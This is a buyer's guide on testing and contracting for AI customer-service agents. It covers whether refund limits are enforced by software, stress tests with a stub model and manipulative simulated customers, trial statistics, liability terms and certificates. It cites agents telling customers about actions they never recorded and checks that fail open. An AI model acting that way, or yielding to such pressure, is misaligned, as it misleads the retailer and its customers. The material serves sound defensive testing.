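| Question for the vendor | Evidence that would settle it | An answer that settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the system applies each of our rules? | A list of the rules, naming the software that applies each one and marking those that rest on a model | "The agent follows all your policies." |
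| Can the agent act without passing the check? | A list of every tool and credential the agent has, with the check that covers each | "Everything runs on our secure platform." |
| Does the check block actions or only record them? | A forbidden request that fails while the buyer watches | A screen that shows the rule as "active" |
| What happens if the model proposes a forbidden action? | The log entry for a blocked request, and the message the customer received | "It wouldn't do that." |
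| What happens if the check crashes or responds slowly? | A test in which the vendor stops the check and refunds stop too | "We have 99.9% uptime." |
| Where does the check get its facts? | The source of each fact, such as the payment system for earlier refunds | "It has the full context of the order." |
| Who can change a limit? | The names of the people and accounts with permission, and the record of the last change | "Only authorised users." |
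| How do you control what the agent promises? | The approved texts, and error rates for any classifier on realistic replies | "It answers only from your content." |
| Which escalation triggers does a model judge? | A list of those triggers, with missed cases for each | "It knows when to bring in a person." |
| What do you log? | The complete record of one refused refund, exported in a form the buyer can read | "Full logs." |
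| Which models do you use, and what happens when you replace one? | Exact versions and settings, the notice period, and test results for the last replacement | "We always use the latest model." |
| What does your success rate measure? | The test conversations, the number of runs and the definition of a failure | "It's 95% accurate." |

Asking whether the agent can bypass the rule check separates two designs that can sound identical in a sales meeting. In one, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the agent decides whether to consult the rule-checking software. In the other, every action has to pass through that software. A vendor with the first design could say that its agent checks refunds against policy, and that would usually be true.

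A check can also be in the right place and block nothing. AWS lets developers run a rule in log-only mode, which records what the rule would have done without applying it and is a sensible way to test a new limit on real traffic. In Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, an engineer switched to this mode and a $2,000 refund that the rule should have stopped went through. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that developers can set the mode for a single rule or for the whole rule engine, and that an engine in this mode enforces none of its rules. One of AWS's sample listings gives a log-only rule the status "ACTIVE", so a salesperson could show the retailer such a screen and sincerely believe the rule was being enforced.

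Some products let an action go ahead when the check on it can't be completed. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a company can have an outside security service approve each tool call. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, if the service returns an error or takes longer than one second, the call goes ahead by default, though an administrator can choose to block it instead. Going ahead is reasonable for looking up a delivery date, but a refund limit should still apply when the service is slow.

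*NOMOS* (2026), a research system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, sets a good standard for evidence about a blocked action. The agent receives an error that names the rule and quotes the policy sentence behind it. The retailer could compare that sentence with its own policy and see at once whether the vendor had understood it.

The question about models may have several answers. Pluto Security tested Copilot Studio and found that a single user message could pass through three models. By default, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed the agent, GPT-4.1 mini handled prompts inside scripted topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer. Builders choose each model separately, so a vendor that names only one may have left out the others.

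### How other checklists compare

The Australian government published a free list, *Questions to ask AI suppliers*, in 2026. It covers nine topics, from data security to environmental impact, and gives questions, signs of a good answer and points to get in writing for each. The list is on a website that the National AI Centre launched in May for businesses and not-for-profits, according to GovTech Review's *National AI Centre launches online portal aimed at SMEs* (2026).

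Its section on testing sets the right standard of proof: "Evidence of testing, not just assurances." It also includes questions about how the supplier manages updates and whether the buyer can test a change before it takes effect. Several of its topics are missing from the table above, and the retailer needs them too. They include whether the supplier trains models on customers' data, where it stores that data, which subcontractors it uses and what happens when the buyer leaves.

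But the Australian list covers AI products of every kind, and none of its questions is about where a rule is enforced. A vendor whose £100 refund limit was only a sentence in the agent's instructions could answer every question honestly and still make a good impression. The retailer should use the Australian questions to assess the supplier as a whole and the table to assess the agent's rules.

Many other published checklists come from companies that sell agents, and they tend to favour those companies' own designs. ASAPP's *10 key questions to ask every generative AI agent solution provider* (2026) includes a question about how the vendor keeps its agent within approved business rules. The recommended answer combines company documents, automated quality checks, filters and models that detect harmful language. A vendor could offer all of these without having any enforced rules. ASAPP also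 advises buyers to look for an agent that can ask an employee for help without handing over the conversation, a feature ASAPP sells.

Zowie's *20 Questions to Ask Before Choosing a Customer AI Agent Platform* (2026) answers most of its questions by pointing to Zowie's product. It advises buyers to look for a deterministic engine, then credits Zowie's with "100% deterministic accuracy". But a deterministic engine can still be inaccurate, because if someone entered a limit of £1,000 instead of £100, it would apply the wrong limit every time.

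Vendors' lists are still worth reading for their questions. Zowie suggests testing the agent with a request that combines a return, an exchange, a loyalty discount and faster shipping, which is a better test than a request about a single cracked kettle. It also suggests asking whether the buyer can test changes before customers see them.

### Preparing a sandbox

A *sandbox* is a copy of the agent with invented customers and a test payment system, so mistakes do no harm. It needs the same rules, tools and settings as the live agent. If the refund check blocks excessive refunds in the sandbox but only logs them for real customers, the agent can pass the tests and still overpay. The vendor should export both configurations so that the retailer can compare them.

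To test Rule 1, which limits each order's refunds to £100, the tester creates an order for a £300 food mixer with no earlier refunds and no approvals. The tester then requests a £130 refund, which the rule forbids, and an £80 refund on a separate order, which should go through.

### Delete the rule from the instructions

The tester removes the £100 limit from everything the model reads. That includes the returns policy, the help articles and the description of the refund tool, as well as the main instructions. Then the tester poses as a customer and asks for £130. There are three possible results:

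- The model requests £130 and the refund service holds it. The limit comes from software outside the model.
- The customer gets £130. Nothing enforces the limit on this route, however well the agent behaved in the demonstration.
- The model declines without requesting anything. This proves nothing, because the model may be cautious by training, or the tester may have missed a copy of the rule.

The tester can make the third result less likely by adding an instruction to refund whatever the customer asks for. A refusal by the model and a block by the software can produce the same transcript, so the tester has to check the log to tell them apart.

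The retailer can also run the opposite test, keeping the £100 sentence but switching off the limit in the sandbox, and count how often the agent overpays. This count measures how well the agent's training alone keeps it within the limit. Stettler and colleagues did something similar in one set of trials, using a refund policy that told the agent to offer a 30-day extension first and a 50% credit only if the customer declined. With the software that would have enforced this order switched off, the main remaining fault was that models sometimes described the extension to the customer without calling the tool that recorded it.

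### Send the forbidden request without the model

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* contains a ready-made version of this test, using a rule that permits refunds under $1,000. The developer sends two requests from the command line straight to the gateway, so the result can't depend on a language model. The gateway allows the $500 refund and denies the $2,000 one.

For Rule 1, the tester sends the £130 request and expects the refund service to hold it. The tester then sends two £60 requests on a fresh order, one after the other, and two more on another fresh order at the same moment. If the service holds the £130 request but pays both refunds in the first pair, it isn't using the order's running total. If it pays both refunds only in the simultaneous pair, the software probably lacks a lock.

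The tester has to send these requests with the agent's own credentials. Otherwise the payment system may refuse them because it doesn't recognise the sender, and the limit won't have been tested. The error should refer to Rule 1.

A refusal here is much stronger evidence than a refusal in the chat, because ordinary code makes the decision and the tester doesn't need to repeat the £130 request a hundred times. But the test covers only the route the tester used, so store credit, vouchers and free replacements each need their own test if the agent has tools for them.

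### Replace the model with a stub

A *stub* is a short program that stands in for a real component during a test. Here it replaces the model and always proposes the forbidden refund. Using stubs is normal in software testing. The *Testing* section of Pydantic's documentation for its agent-building toolkit recommends replacing the real model to avoid its cost, delays and variability. Pydantic supplies a stand-in whose output comes from a function the tester writes.

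A direct request tests the refund service, while a stub also tests the vendor's software around it, including what happens after a block. The tester might program the stub to request a £130 refund, repeat the request ten times, add a false note that a manager has approved it, and finally tell the customer in writing that the £130 is on its way.

If no money leaves, the limit holds even when the model misbehaves in these particular ways. If money leaves on the second attempt, the block only delays a refund, as with the PolicyGuide gate that let repeated attempts through. If no money leaves but the customer receives the false confirmation, Rule 1 holds, but nothing compares the agent's messages with its payments.

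Many vendors won't let a buyer replace the model in a hosted product. In that case, the vendor can run the test while the buyer watches and chooses the amounts.

The same stub can test parts of the other rules. For Rule 2, which forbids unlisted discounts, it can produce promises such as "The next one's on us", and the tester can see which reach the customer. For Rule 3, which sends injury reports to a person within a minute, the tester can set the injury flag by hand and check that the request arrives in the staff queue. These tests don't show whether the real agent would make such a promise or recognise an injury.

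### Change the limit

The tester lowers the limit from £100 to £50, waits briefly, and then sends an £80 refund request directly. The wait is needed because AWS warns that changes to its rules take a few seconds to apply. The refund service should now hold the £80, and the log should show who changed the limit, when, and the old and new values.

| What happens | What it proves |
|---|---|
| The service holds the £80, and the log shows the change | The setting controls the check, and the retailer can later establish which limit applied |
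| The service holds the £80, but the log shows no change | The limit works, but someone could raise it on Friday and restore it on Monday without leaving a trace |
| The service pays the £80 | The setting doesn't control the check, and may only alter a sentence that the model reads |

The tester should then try to change the limit from an employee account that lacks permission to do so, and from the agent's own account. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log.

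### How many clean trials are enough?

These tests suit Rule 1 because code can apply it. When a rule depends on something the model has only been trained to do, such as recognise an injury, the retailer has to run many conversations and count the failures.

If it finds none, the calculation used earlier for the 80 payment tasks gives the highest failure rate, *p*, that the result leaves plausible. It assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another. For *n* clean trials, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5% gives:

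*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
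| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

These are upper limits at 95% confidence. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty batches of 300 trials would be completely clean.

The last column assumes that the trials resemble the retailer's ordinary conversations. If all 300 trials involve customers asking for a discount, the 1% applies only to those customers. If 2,000 of the 50,000 ask for one, the limit would be 20 unauthorised promises instead of 500. The retailer therefore needs to know what kinds of conversations the vendor tested, as well as how many.

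One failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The vendor may then adjust the instructions and run another batch of 300, which is fine if it reports both batches. If it reports only the clean one, the result is much weaker evidence. With a true failure rate of 1%, a single batch of 300 has about a 5% chance of being clean, but a vendor that runs ten batches has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch.

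### When 300 trials are worth fewer than 300

The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to a scripted demonstration, because the vendor chose the conversations, has probably rehearsed them and would have dropped any that went badly. Thirty successful demonstrations show that the agent can follow a rule, but they give no upper bound on how often it fails to.

Repeating the same conversation causes a different problem. Suppose the tester writes 30 messages about injuries and runs each ten times. If the agent treats a given message the same way every time, the 300 trials contain only 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the upper limit is about 10%. In practice the repeats will be partly alike. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials they are worth by dividing by a correction, where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1:

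*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If each message is repeated ten times and the correlation *ρ* between repeats is 0.5, 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%. *ρ* can't be estimated from a run with no failures, so the safest assumption is that each message counts only once, however often it is repeated.

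Testing new wording is therefore usually a better use of the retailer's time than repeating the same message. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as support tickets and online orders. They succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original requests and 88.1% when the requests had different wording, irrelevant details or corrections partway through, so the failure rate nearly quadrupled. The retailer shouldn't expect the same numbers, because the study had only 20 tasks, used older models and measured whether agents finished tasks, not whether they broke rules. But the retailer can copy the method by varying the words, the order of the facts and the spelling in one injury message, then adding a long complaint about the courier.

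Some tests need to be repeated, because an agent can respond to the same message with different actions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings of it. They left rule-breaking out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the serious damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. A buyer should likewise ask for a separate count of broken rules.

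Determined customers weaken the inference most. The 3/*n* rule applies to customers like those in the trials, but someone who wants £130 will keep trying different stories until one works, and may then post it online. A method that works in 1% of random attempts may work almost every time for people who know it.

Long conversations give persistent customers more chances to get a forbidden request granted. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with simulated customers of this kind, after putting an imaginary retailer's policy in the models' instructions. The agent failed in 28% to 48% of the conversations, depending on the model. These failures include cases where the agent resisted the forbidden request but didn't complete a permitted one. When the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request, the average failure rate rose from 39% to 56%. Sending two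 of the models the full policy again before the forbidden request didn't help.

Some of the retailer's trials should reach the difficult request only after several ordinary ones. A second model can play the customer to save time, but someone has to read a sample of the conversations. Hashemi Rad and colleagues had to discard some runs because their simulated customer refused to be manipulative. A tester who missed this would count a polite conversation as evidence that the agent resists pressure.

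### Test again after each update

The retailer's results apply only to the version it tested, because a change of model, instructions or documents can alter what the agent does. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in ability across 15 models had brought only small gains in reliability, so a more capable replacement may be only slightly more reliable.

The retailer should keep its tests and run them again:

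- The direct request, the stub and the change of limit take minutes once someone has written them. They should run after every change to the tools, the refund service or the vendor's software.
- The sampled conversations should run after every change to a model, its settings, the instructions or the documents. A smaller set should also run every month, in case the vendor changes something without telling the retailer.

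The tester should run the old and new versions on the same conversations, but small differences in the results are hard to interpret. Suppose the old version had no failures in 300 trials and the new one had three. If the two were equally reliable, all three failures would fall on the new version about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a decline. Even so, three missed injuries under Rule 3 are worth investigating, and the tester can run those messages on both versions many more times.

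The retailer should also keep some test conversations hidden from the vendor. A vendor that has seen every test can adjust the agent's instructions until it passes, without improving how the agent handles unfamiliar wording. The retailer should add each failure found in real conversations to the test set, after removing the customer's personal details.

### Without a sandbox

A small shop with no engineer, whose vendor offers no sandbox, can still test Rule 1 on the live agent with its own money. The owner places a £10 order, lowers the refund limit to £5 at a quiet time of day and asks the agent for the £10 back. If the refund goes through, nothing has enforced the new limit. If it doesn't, the log should show whether the software held the refund or the model declined it. Any real customer who asks for a refund during those few minutes has to wait for a person, which does little harm. The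 test also shows whether the shop can change the limit and see the log.

Deleting a rule from a live agent's instructions is riskier, because real customers would be talking to it. The shop should ask the vendor to run that test on a demonstration account during a video call, with the shop choosing the amounts. If the shop's payment provider has a test mode, the shop can also ask the vendor to send the forbidden refund there directly.

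Some security products include their own test. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* gives buyers a phrase to type into a Copilot Studio agent, which the outside check should always block within a second. A successful test shows that the check is connected and can block a message, but not that it can detect a £130 refund or that it will block anything when it responds slowly.

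A small buyer can test rules that the agent only tends to follow by launching gradually and having an employee read every conversation. At 20 conversations a day, that gives a sample of 300 in 15 days. During the launch, the agent could draft refunds for the employee to approve instead of paying them, so a mistake would take up only a few seconds of the employee's time. Three hundred ordinary conversations may include only two or three reports of injuries, so the buyer should also write a few dozen such messages and send them to the agent.

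## What can contracts and certificates add?

An agent that passed every test in March can still overpay customers in June. A contract can make the vendor share the loss, though it can't prevent the overpayments. It can also give the retailer rights, such as notice before the model changes. Certificates provide an outside assessor's opinion of how the vendor works.

### Who pays when the agent errs

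A customer who loses money because of the agent claims against the retailer, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, and doesn't need to know that a vendor exists. The retailer can then try to recover its loss from the vendor, and that claim depends mostly on their contract. The contract won't reduce what the retailer owes the customer. As Astris Law's *AI agent liability* explains, a vendor's terms bind the buyer and the vendor, but not the buyer's customers or a regulator.

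Suppose the retailer pays the vendor £30,000 a year. A faulty update switches off the £100 limit for a weekend, and the agent pays £45,000 in refunds without the required approval. The returns policy allowed £9,000 of that, so the retailer has lost £36,000.

| What the contract contains | Most the retailer could recover |
|---|---|
| Software supplied "as is", with no promise about the limit | Probably nothing |
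| A promise that the limit will hold, and a cap of one year's fees | £30,000 |
| The same promise, and a cap of three years' fees | £36,000 |

The cost of a promised discount is harder to recover. If the retailer honours 20% off for 500 customers, the vendor may argue that the cost is lost revenue, which many contracts exclude. The contract should therefore list excess refunds and honoured promises as losses the vendor will cover.

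### What vendors accept and exclude

Under many technology agreements, the customer bears the risk of an agent's actions, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026). Suppliers usually provide the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and reliability. Many also warn customers not to rely on its outputs, which for an agent include its actions.

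The trade publication Reworked reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic also disclaim accuracy, exclude consequential losses and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. A vendor that builds on one of their models can therefore recover little from the developer, which helps explain why it offers its own customers so little protection.

In English law, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 fills some of the gap by adding a term to service contracts that requires the supplier to use reasonable care and skill. A court would compare the vendor's work with the prevailing standard in the industry. The duty doesn't require any particular level of accuracy, so a vendor that developed and tested its agent carefully could meet it even if the agent then paid a refund it shouldn't have.

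Contracts often replace this implied duty with "good industry practice". Mondaq's briefing on agent contracts suggests this might include testing for invented answers before launch, starting with tightly restricted agents, recording incidents and documenting known limitations. It also notes that the industry has no widely accepted standards for agents yet. Like the implied duty, good industry practice concerns how the vendor works and probably doesn't require error-free results.

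A retailer that proves a vendor was careless must also prove that the carelessness caused the loss. This is difficult when the same model can respond differently to the same request. It is much easier when an enforced rule fails, because a log showing that the refund check didn't run leaves little room for dispute.

Two other common terms deserve attention:

- **Indemnities.** An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, often including its legal costs. Vendors commonly offer one for claims that their software infringes someone's intellectual property. It wouldn't help with a customer whom the agent had misled about a discount.
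- **Human review.** Many contracts require the buyer to have people check the agent's outputs and actions. A retailer that buys an agent to answer customers without staff involvement would break that term in its first conversation. It should limit the duty to cases that the agent hands over.

A court might not enforce every exclusion as written, but a retailer relying on that argument would already be in an expensive dispute. English judges are reluctant to interpret a contract in a way that reduces a party's main obligation to a "mere declaration of intent". According to Mondaq's briefing, it is unclear how they would treat these exclusions once an agent works without human checkpoints.

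### Terms that make the customer "solely responsible"

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (9 November 2026) described a provider whose updated Commercial Terms made business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The law firm didn't name the provider, but the terms' title and wording match those Meta had published for businesses using Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the clause, which also makes customers bear all risks from the AI features and the content those features produce.

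The clause never took effect. Meta first planned to introduce the terms on 30 October, then on 20 November, but news of a pause came on 5 November, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026). The Commercial Terms from March 2024 remain in force. Meta's current terms for AI-generated adverts make advertisers "solely responsible" for determining whether the output they use is correct. The paused clause also covered changes that Meta's features made automatically.

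Meta's Business AI Terms matter more to a company that wants an agent, since they cover agents that answer customers on WhatsApp, among other things. According to National Law Review, they require the business to indemnify Meta against claims arising from the business's use of the agent. If the agent misstated a refund policy, the business could face the customer's claim and also owe Meta its defence costs. These terms aren't among the four documents that Meta paused, so this duty presumably still applies.

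OpenAI's terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub include a release, an agreement to give up certain claims. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI revised the terms on 18 November, after criticism from lawyers, and tied the release to claims arising from a business's own "Business Agent", a chatbot for its customers. One lawyer told Digiday that a business could still sue for money, though that might not be practical.

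A small retailer would have to accept or reject standard terms like these as written. Manic (2026), in *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms*, advises businesses to plan as if Meta's terms will never improve. That is sensible for budgeting, because a retailer on such terms should assume it will pay for every mistake itself.

### When someone sues the vendor directly

A vendor's terms don't always protect it from people who never agreed to them. *Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring case in a US federal court in California, is the main test of this so far. Job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them by age, race, sex and disability. Workday replied that it was a software vendor, not an employer. The court found it plausible that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, meaning a party that acts on their behalf, because the employers had delegated screening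 and recommendations to its tools.

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for certain applicants over 40 to pursue their age claims against Workday together. In June 2026 it let large parts of the amended case continue, according to Mondaq's briefing on vendor liability. It also refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal on an age discrimination issue. None of these rulings establishes that the tools discriminated.

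The argument could spread beyond hiring. According to Hill (2026), a senior New York enforcement attorney warned in November that terms of service might not fully shield the makers of an agent that mishandles users' money. The attorney pointed to product liability, the law on defective products, as a possible basis for consumers' claims.

Neither development would necessarily help the retailer. *Mobley* concerns hiring decisions under US discrimination law, while the retailer's agent decides refunds. Even if a customer successfully sued the vendor, a broad indemnity could require the retailer to pay the vendor back.

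### A promise for each kind of mechanism

The retailer will gain more by asking for promises the vendor can keep. A vendor can reasonably warrant that an enforced rule will hold. For a trained tendency, it can promise a measured failure rate, a way to test that rate and a remedy if the agent does worse.

A clause for Rule 1, in plain words, might be:

> The vendor's software will not pay a refund or issue store credit that takes the total for an order above £100, unless a named employee of the retailer has approved that amount for that order and the approval is unused. This applies whatever the customer writes or the model produces. If the check cannot run, the software will hold the payment. If the vendor breaks this promise, it will repay every refund that the check should have held and the returns policy did not allow, up to £90,000 a year. It need not pay if the log shows that the retailer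 raised the limit or recorded a false approval.

This wording suits a limit in the vendor's software. A limit in the retailer's own refund service protects the retailer better, but the vendor can't fairly warrant code it doesn't run. The vendor can still promise that the agent will have no tool, password or key that pays customers by another route.

Rule 2 rests mostly on a trained tendency, so its clause sets a rate:

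> The agent will have no way to create a discount, and no more than 1 in 1,000 of its replies will promise one that is not on the price list. Each quarter, a reviewer acceptable to both companies will read 3,000 randomly chosen replies and the messages before them. If seven or more replies contain such a promise, the vendor will return a fifth of that quarter's fees, correct the fault and pay for a second sample within 30 days. If the second sample also contains seven or more, the retailer may end the contract without charge and reclaim any fees paid in advance.

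The number seven matters as much as the promised rate. At exactly 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 contains three unauthorised promises on average, but some samples will contain more by chance. If the true rate is *r*, the number in the sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with an average of *λ* = 3,000*r*. The chance of finding at least seven is:

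P(7 or more) = 1 − Σ *e*^(−*λ*) *λ*^*j* / *j*!, adding the terms from *j* = 0 to 6

| True rate of unauthorised promises | Chance that the sample triggers the remedy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 39% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 79% |

A vendor that keeps its promise will therefore rarely have to pay because of bad luck, but one whose agent fails twice as often as promised will avoid paying in most quarters. A larger sample would distinguish the two more reliably, but reading even this one takes 25 hours at 30 seconds a reply.

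A random sample of replies will also include few attempts by determined customers to obtain unauthorised promises. The retailer could add a second target to the contract, with its own rate, for a fresh set of test conversations each quarter. A vendor that meets the first target could still send 100 unauthorised promises in every 100,000 replies, so the contract should state who pays to honour them.

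### The vendor's case against guarantees

Vendors have good reasons to be careful about what they guarantee. The retailer writes some of the instructions and can change them without telling the vendor, and the model's developer can retire the model. A vendor that earns £30,000 a year can't sensibly accept unlimited liability for software that might issue thousands of refunds in a weekend. A strict guarantee could also make the agent worse, because the easiest way to avoid unauthorised promises is to stop it discussing prices.

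The retailer can answer most of this. The £100 limit doesn't depend on the instructions or the model, so changes to either don't justify refusing a warranty against overpayment. For the rate in the Rule 2 clause, the vendor can ask to test the retailer's new instructions before they go live. If the retailer refuses, it should be responsible for any failures they cause.

Model changes are mostly the vendor's responsibility. The vendor chose the model's developer, receives the developer's notices and can pin a version for as long as it is available, while the retailer has no say in these matters. Mondaq's briefing on vendor liability argues that liability should reflect who controls the model, its updates and its testing. It recommends basing the liability cap on the harm the system could foreseeably cause rather than on the subscription price.

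So a vendor has good reason not to guarantee every sentence its agent writes, but little reason to refuse a warranty on a limit it advertises as enforced. If it refuses even when the warranty has a cap and an exception for the retailer's own changes, the retailer should ask again which software applies the limit.

The two companies may still disagree about whose change caused a failure. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), Mayer Brown expects such disputes to depend on the contract, the guardrails in place, how far the buyer had customised the agent and the prompts it had written. The configuration history would therefore be evidence in a claim for money, so the retailer should keep its own copy.

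### Changes, logs, incidents and exit

Mayer Brown also foresees disputes over updates that make an agent less accurate or slower. Its suggestion is that users might rely on a duty of good faith even if the contract doesn't mention updates. English law has no general duty of good faith in commercial contracts, so a British retailer should write the protection down. The terms could be:

- **Model changes.** The vendor gives 60 days' notice before it changes a model version or its settings, and offers a sandbox with the new version. It passes on a developer's retirement notice within five working days. It can make urgent security changes at once but must report them the same day.
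- **Logs.** The vendor exports the full log every month and supplies the complete record of any named conversation within five working days. It also helps if a customer or regulator brings a claim, since a contract that is silent on cooperation may leave the retailer unable to explain what happened.
- **Incidents.** The vendor reports any failure of a check within 24 hours, including one that happened to another buyer using the same software. The retailer otherwise has no way to learn that a limit identical to its own has failed elsewhere.
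- **Exit.** The retailer can leave on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The vendor then exports the remaining logs and old policy versions, and the retailer cancels the agent's credentials.

A small buyer may find exit terms easier to negotiate than a higher liability cap. Mondaq's briefing on agent contracts says termination without cause may be the cleanest way out when an agent hasn't met the buyer's goals. It also recommends a trial with agreed success measures before a longer commitment, which lets the retailer make passing its acceptance tests a condition of the contract.

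The retailer also needs to know which other documents it accepts by signing the contract. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from software agreements that binds the customer to the "most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. A retailer that signs such a clause accepts future changes to those terms by a company it may never have dealt with.

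Such changes can affect an ordinary support chat. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to the end users of products built on its Claude models, and Anthropic may limit or suspend access if it suspects a violation. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) points out that a company with a customer-facing chatbot could suffer for its users' behaviour. One new rule bans sustained and needless cruelty towards the model but doesn't cover ordinary frustration, so a customer who swears about a kettle is unlikely to break it. The vendor should still have to tell the retailer at once about any warning it receives from the developer.

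Changes to the vendor's own terms should require the retailer's written agreement. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court*, a 2007 American case, a phone company posted new terms on its website without telling customers. The court treated the revised terms as a new offer that an unaware customer hadn't accepted, as Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026) explains. A retailer shouldn't rely on that argument, because one sentence in the contract can make its written agreement a requirement.

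### What certificates examine

Vendors often answer questions about reliability with the name of a certificate. Three common ones cover quite different things.

| Certificate or report | What the assessor examines | Does it test the retailer's £100 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, other areas | Only if the limit is among the controls in the report |
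| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI, including responsibilities and risk assessments | No |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's safeguards, including independent technical tests | Not unless the tests use the retailer's own set-up |

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and *processing integrity*, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, accurate, timely and authorised.

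Processing integrity is the closest of these to Rule 1, so the retailer should find out whether the report includes it. Even without it, a Type 2 report can support some of the conditions for a guarantee. For example, the accountant may have sampled changes to the vendor's software and confirmed that someone approved each one. That makes an employee less likely to be able to quietly remove a refund check, but it doesn't show that the check works.

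ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to develop or use AI. A certified vendor has to assess risks, consider how its systems affect people and keep improving its processes. It could do all this well and still sell an agent whose refund limit is only written in its instructions. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, so the retailer should check its scope.

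AIUC-1 comes closest to the retailer's concerns because it was written for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance, and covers security, safety and reliability, among other subjects. Its technical tests include attempts to make an agent give harmful or invented answers and misuse its tools. Passing them can show that a product resists common attacks, but the retailer adds its own limits, documents and instructions afterwards. A vendor could pass with one customer's configuration and sell the retailer another in which nobody has connected the refund check.

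For any of the three, the retailer should ask for the full report and check which product and dates it covers and what exceptions the assessor found. It can then ask the vendor to show which finding, if any, concerns refunds.

Some insurers now cover losses from AI errors, while others have added AI exclusions to ordinary business policies. The retailer should ask its broker to confirm in writing whether its own policy covers excess refunds and unauthorised promises made by the AI agent, and whether the vendor's insurance would pay the retailer or only the vendor.
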